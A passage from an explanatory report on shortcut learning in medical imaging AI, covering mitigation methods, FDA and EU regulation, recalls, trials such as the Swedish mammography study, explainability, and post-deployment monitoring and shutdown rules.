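| Marking the disease | Natural: chest drains; other clues not identified | Radiologists' time |
| Balancing | Natural: hospital, with mixed results; sex, with a strengthened link | Shortcut labels and cases that break the link |
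| Adversarial training | Natural: projection; sex, with a strengthened link | Shortcut labels and cases that break the link |
| Splitting the features | Sex, with a strengthened link; planted filter | Shortcut labels and cases that break the link |
| Pretraining on a related disease | Real traits, with a forced link | A related disease without the link |
| Clean teacher | Planted noise and squares; simulated brain changes | A small clean dataset |
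| Medical pretraining | Planted tags, smoothing and noise; sex, with a forced link | A suitable pretrained model |

Chest drains offer the best test, because researchers know what the shortcut is and can evaluate models separately on patients with and without a drain. Rueckel and colleagues narrowed the performance gap between those groups by outlining the air around the lung in training images, though they also added images from other sites. Boland and colleagues suggest extending their method to patient demographics next.

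Real data also contain several shortcuts at once. Müller and Berens warn that a model can switch to another clue after a developer suppresses the first, as the knee X-ray models did when researchers tried to stop them predicting who ate beans. The student network of Boland and colleagues resisted two planted marks together, but its teacher had been trained on images free of both. A developer with hospital data cannot be sure of having such clean images, and has to test the corrected model for other shortcuts.

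## What should be required before and during clinical use?

A developer who has suppressed one shortcut can't be sure that no others remain. Regulators and hospitals therefore have to decide what evidence to ask for when nobody knows everything a model relies on.

### American rules

Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The procedure does not require prospective testing on people, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

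The most detailed official advice on shortcuts is in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft that binds nobody. In it, the FDA warns that models can learn features peculiar to one scanner or clinic, and gives the example of melanoma photographs that include a ruler. It adds that such faults are particularly hard to find when the test data contain the same confounder as the training data. The agency recommends that manufacturers:

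- take test data from sites that supplied no development data, and says that at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate;
- report results by patient group, site, equipment (such as camera brand) and other relevant confounders;
- tell users where the data came from and what the device's known limitations are.

Testing at three new sites would probably have exposed the COVID-19 detectors that relied on side markers. This testing would be less likely to expose a model that relies on chest drains, unless the manufacturer also reported results for patients without them.

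Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but the FDA generally does not require a plan for monitoring the performance of 510(k) devices. In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), a notice inviting comments from the public, the FDA acknowledged that manufacturers test many devices mainly on past data, and that these tests are not designed to predict how a device will behave as clinics change.

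### What changed in 2026

The Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt some radiology programs from 510(k) premarket review, offering to monitor its products after sale in return. The petition covered four types of software, including programs that flag urgent scans (AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). The FDA refused in a letter of April 1, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. A final order followed on September 17, as Taiwan's Yam News reported in *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (2026).

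The FDA has not finalized its 2025 draft guidance. Finishing it was on the agency's lower-priority list for fiscal 2026 but is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

The FDA (2026) has so far published only a discussion paper on generative AI, which includes the vision-language models that answer questions about scans. No authorised device used generative AI as of September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

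Updates are also difficult because the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, while AI models are expected to change (Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). Since 2025, final FDA guidance has explained how a manufacturer can agree on a plan for future updates in advance. Retraining can introduce a new shortcut, so the plan should include tests on matched sets as well as an overall score.

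Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write specific rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use for their own patients. He would not regulate these models as commercial devices or leave them unregulated (RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*).

### European rules

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI in most medical devices as high-risk. Industry groups wanted manufacturers to follow the medical device regulations alone, but the final compromise requires them to meet both sets of rules, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

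A 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk duties for medical devices by a year, to August 2, 2028. The European Parliament backed the delay by 423 votes to 57 to allow time for standards and support measures, and the amendment is now law (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, the provision most relevant to shortcuts, requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and reflective of the setting where the system will be used. Developers must also examine the data for possible biases. The article does not specify how many hospitals the test data must come from. Until 2028, manufacturers work under the existing device regulations, which require clinical evaluation and monitoring after sale but contain no specific rules on training data.

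### What manufacturers disclose

Public evidence on authorised devices is limited. Windecker and colleagues found clinical performance studies for about half of the 903 AI devices they examined. For a quarter of the devices, no such studies had been done, according to the public documents. Only 2% of the studies were randomised trials. Fewer than a third reported results by sex, and a quarter covered age groups.

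*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. The main outcome measured was accuracy or a similar stand-in for patient outcomes in 28 of those trials, and something that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness, in three. Nine trials reported results by subgroup. The researchers found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they probably missed some, especially trials that began after authorisation.

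### What recalls reveal

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of the same 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled by August 2024. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one.

Missing studies may not explain that difference. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, against 2.1% for software alone, and hardware faults such as a bad cable are unrelated to shortcut learning. After the researchers accounted for several characteristics, the estimated one-year recall risk for a typical device was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

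The most common problems among recalled devices involved how people used them (12 devices), the software (11) and the output (10). None of these categories is specific to shortcuts. If a program misses a collapsed lung because there is no drain, the error looks like any other miss, so perhaps nobody will report it as a malfunction. Recall figures therefore can't show how often shortcuts harm patients.

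### How a shortcut does harm

Most of the evidence of harm comes from stored images and records, and the last step, to an injured patient, is usually an inference.

| Harm | What researchers have documented | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Missed early cases | CheXNet did little better than chance when only the healthy patients had tubes | Delayed treatment of a patient without a drain |
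| False alarms | Ink raised the number of harmless moles flagged from 17 to 58 of 107 | Unnecessary biopsies |
| Double counting | A small loss of accuracy for a simulated radiologist | Any effect on real doctors |
| Sudden failure | A different scanner or laboratory changed at least 7% of cancer predictions | A shortcut failing overnight in a clinic |

Double counting can greatly change the estimated risk for a single patient. Suppose 5% of all patients who have a hip X-ray have a fracture, but 20% of those who have just fallen do. A radiologist who knows about the fall multiplies the odds of a fracture by 4.75 and so starts at 20%. The program also gives 20%, but only because it has recognised the scanner in the emergency department, where staff send people who fall. If the radiologist treats the score as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by 4.75 again and arrives at 54%.

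*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's health-record model for sepsis in April 2020, after the pandemic changed the mix of patients and the model began to give spurious alerts. The failure doesn't show that the model had learned a shortcut, but a model that relies on a local hospital practice could fail just as suddenly when that practice changes.

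### Reporting standards

Reporting standards are the easiest safeguard to adopt. In 2024, Collins, Moons and colleagues published TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist for papers on prediction models. Several items would help readers spot a shortcut. Authors should state how and when they measured each input, which treatments patients had received, and how the test data differ from the training data. An author who follows the checklist would have to report it if most patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain.

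PROBAST+AI, which Moons and colleagues published in 2025, is a tool for assessing studies of prediction models. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. It updates PROBAST, which Roberts and colleagues used to rate the COVID-19 detectors.

Neither tool requires researchers to run a matched test or edit images, so a paper can report everything correctly and still describe a model that relies on a shortcut.

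### A silent trial

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on its current patients but hides the output from the doctors treating them. Staff later compare the output with the diagnoses.

To find shortcuts, the hospital should also record the conditions under which the model produced each score, such as which scanner was used, whether the patient already had a drain, and whether a doctor had already ordered tests. It needs enough patients without the suspected shortcut. A hospital that sees 100 collapsed lungs a year, 20 of them without a drain, will collect only about ten undrained cases in six months. Ten cases are enough to distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 40%, but not from one of 75%.

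### A randomised trial

A silent trial can't show what happens when doctors see the output. A reader study can, by comparing doctors' performance on stored images with and without the program. The FDA says that reader studies typically serve as the main test for programs that help doctors interpret images. These studies would detect harm from double counting, although doctors may behave differently when no patient is waiting.

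A randomised trial also measures what happens to patients. The largest in this field compared two ways of reading mammograms for about 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, a program estimated the risk of cancer and marked the images to guide radiologists, and most low-risk mammograms had only one reader. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

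| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI did not increase false alarms. The women were randomly allocated, so differences between patients or hospitals are unlikely to explain the higher detection rate. Even if it relied on a shortcut, the program and radiologists together still found more cancers in those clinics.

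The benefit to patients is less certain. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening, and that difference was not statistically significant. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused illness.

The trial also used a single AI program and one type of mammography machine in one country. A program that depended on that machine's image texture would have done well throughout the trial but could fail on another manufacturer's images.

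### Does a model have to explain itself?

Some researchers think doctors should not use a model whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Caruana's main example is a pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk. Doctors noticed this pattern only because a related model was readable.

Others think good results are enough. The philosopher Alex London points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current methods can't reliably explain an individual decision, and that developers should test models thoroughly instead. The experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, in which saliency maps often failed to reveal an unknown shortcut, support their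 argument.

Trials alone can miss harm to a small group of patients, because a trial's main result is an average. Suppose each group in a trial of the pneumonia model has 2,000 patients, including 100 with asthma. Six of the asthma patients die under usual care, and 20 die when doctors follow the model's advice and send them home. If 209 of the other patients die in each group, total deaths are 215 and 229. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time, so the trial would seem to show that the model is safe. Comparing only the asthma patients would reveal the danger, but someone has to think to do it.

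A readable model can suggest which comparison to make. For health records with a few dozen inputs, readable models can be about as accurate as opaque ones, so there is little reason to use an opaque one. For images, explanations are too unreliable to be a condition of use, and a convincing heat map could make doctors trust a faulty model. Trial evidence on patient outcomes is a better requirement for image models, provided the trial also reports results for groups in which a known shortcut is missing.

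### Monitoring after the trial

The Swedish result applies to the program and machines in the trial. If either one changes, the hospital needs to monitor the model to know whether it still works. Monitoring finds some faults much faster than others.

Suppose one scanner produces 200 X-rays a day, and 1% of the patients are ill. The model flags 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones, so it flags about 22 X-rays a day. After a software update, the model starts flagging 25% of the healthy patients. The daily count rises to about 51, far outside normal variation, and staff could notice by the evening. They would notice much later if they counted flags only for the whole hospital, because the other scanners would dilute the change.

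Suppose the update instead lowers the model's sensitivity from 90% to 60%. The model would flag about 21 X-rays a day, so the count would hardly change. Staff could find this fault only by comparing the model's output with confirmed diagnoses, which may take weeks to arrive. After ten days, the model would have found about 12 of roughly 20 ill patients, when it should have found 18.

### Checking each patient's image

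A hospital could also try to prevent errors by checking each image before using a device on it. In *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the Paragon Health Institute, an American policy organisation, proposes a voluntary tool that compares a patient's image with the data used to train and test the device. If the image is an outlier, the doctor can decide not to use the device, seek a second check, or give its output less weight. Manufacturers would not have to publish their training data. The institute argues that certifying a device for the whole population gives little information about an individual patient, and that its tool would also account for differences in equipment and technique.

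Such a check could warn a doctor about an unfamiliar scanner. It would do less against a shortcut, because an image the model misreads may look ordinary. An X-ray of a small collapsed lung without a drain resembles thousands of healthy X-rays in the training data. The result also depends on how the tool measures similarity. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that the similarity between X-rays in foundation models depended far more on the source dataset than on the medical findings. Researchers would therefore need to test whether the images the check marks as outliers are the ones that models get wrong.

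### When to switch a model off

In its 2025 request for comment, the FDA asked manufacturers and hospitals what prompts them to evaluate a device more closely and how they define and respond to falling performance. It proposed no threshold, which leaves the decision largely to manufacturers and hospitals.

A hospital can set rules for the model's use before it goes live. It could pause the model on any scanner where the number of flags leaves the expected range, and whenever confirmed diagnoses show that sensitivity has fallen below an agreed minimum. Planned changes, such as a new scanner or a new policy on lactate tests, could require another silent trial before doctors see the scores again. The rules should also name a person with the authority to stop the model, and staff need to know how to work without it.
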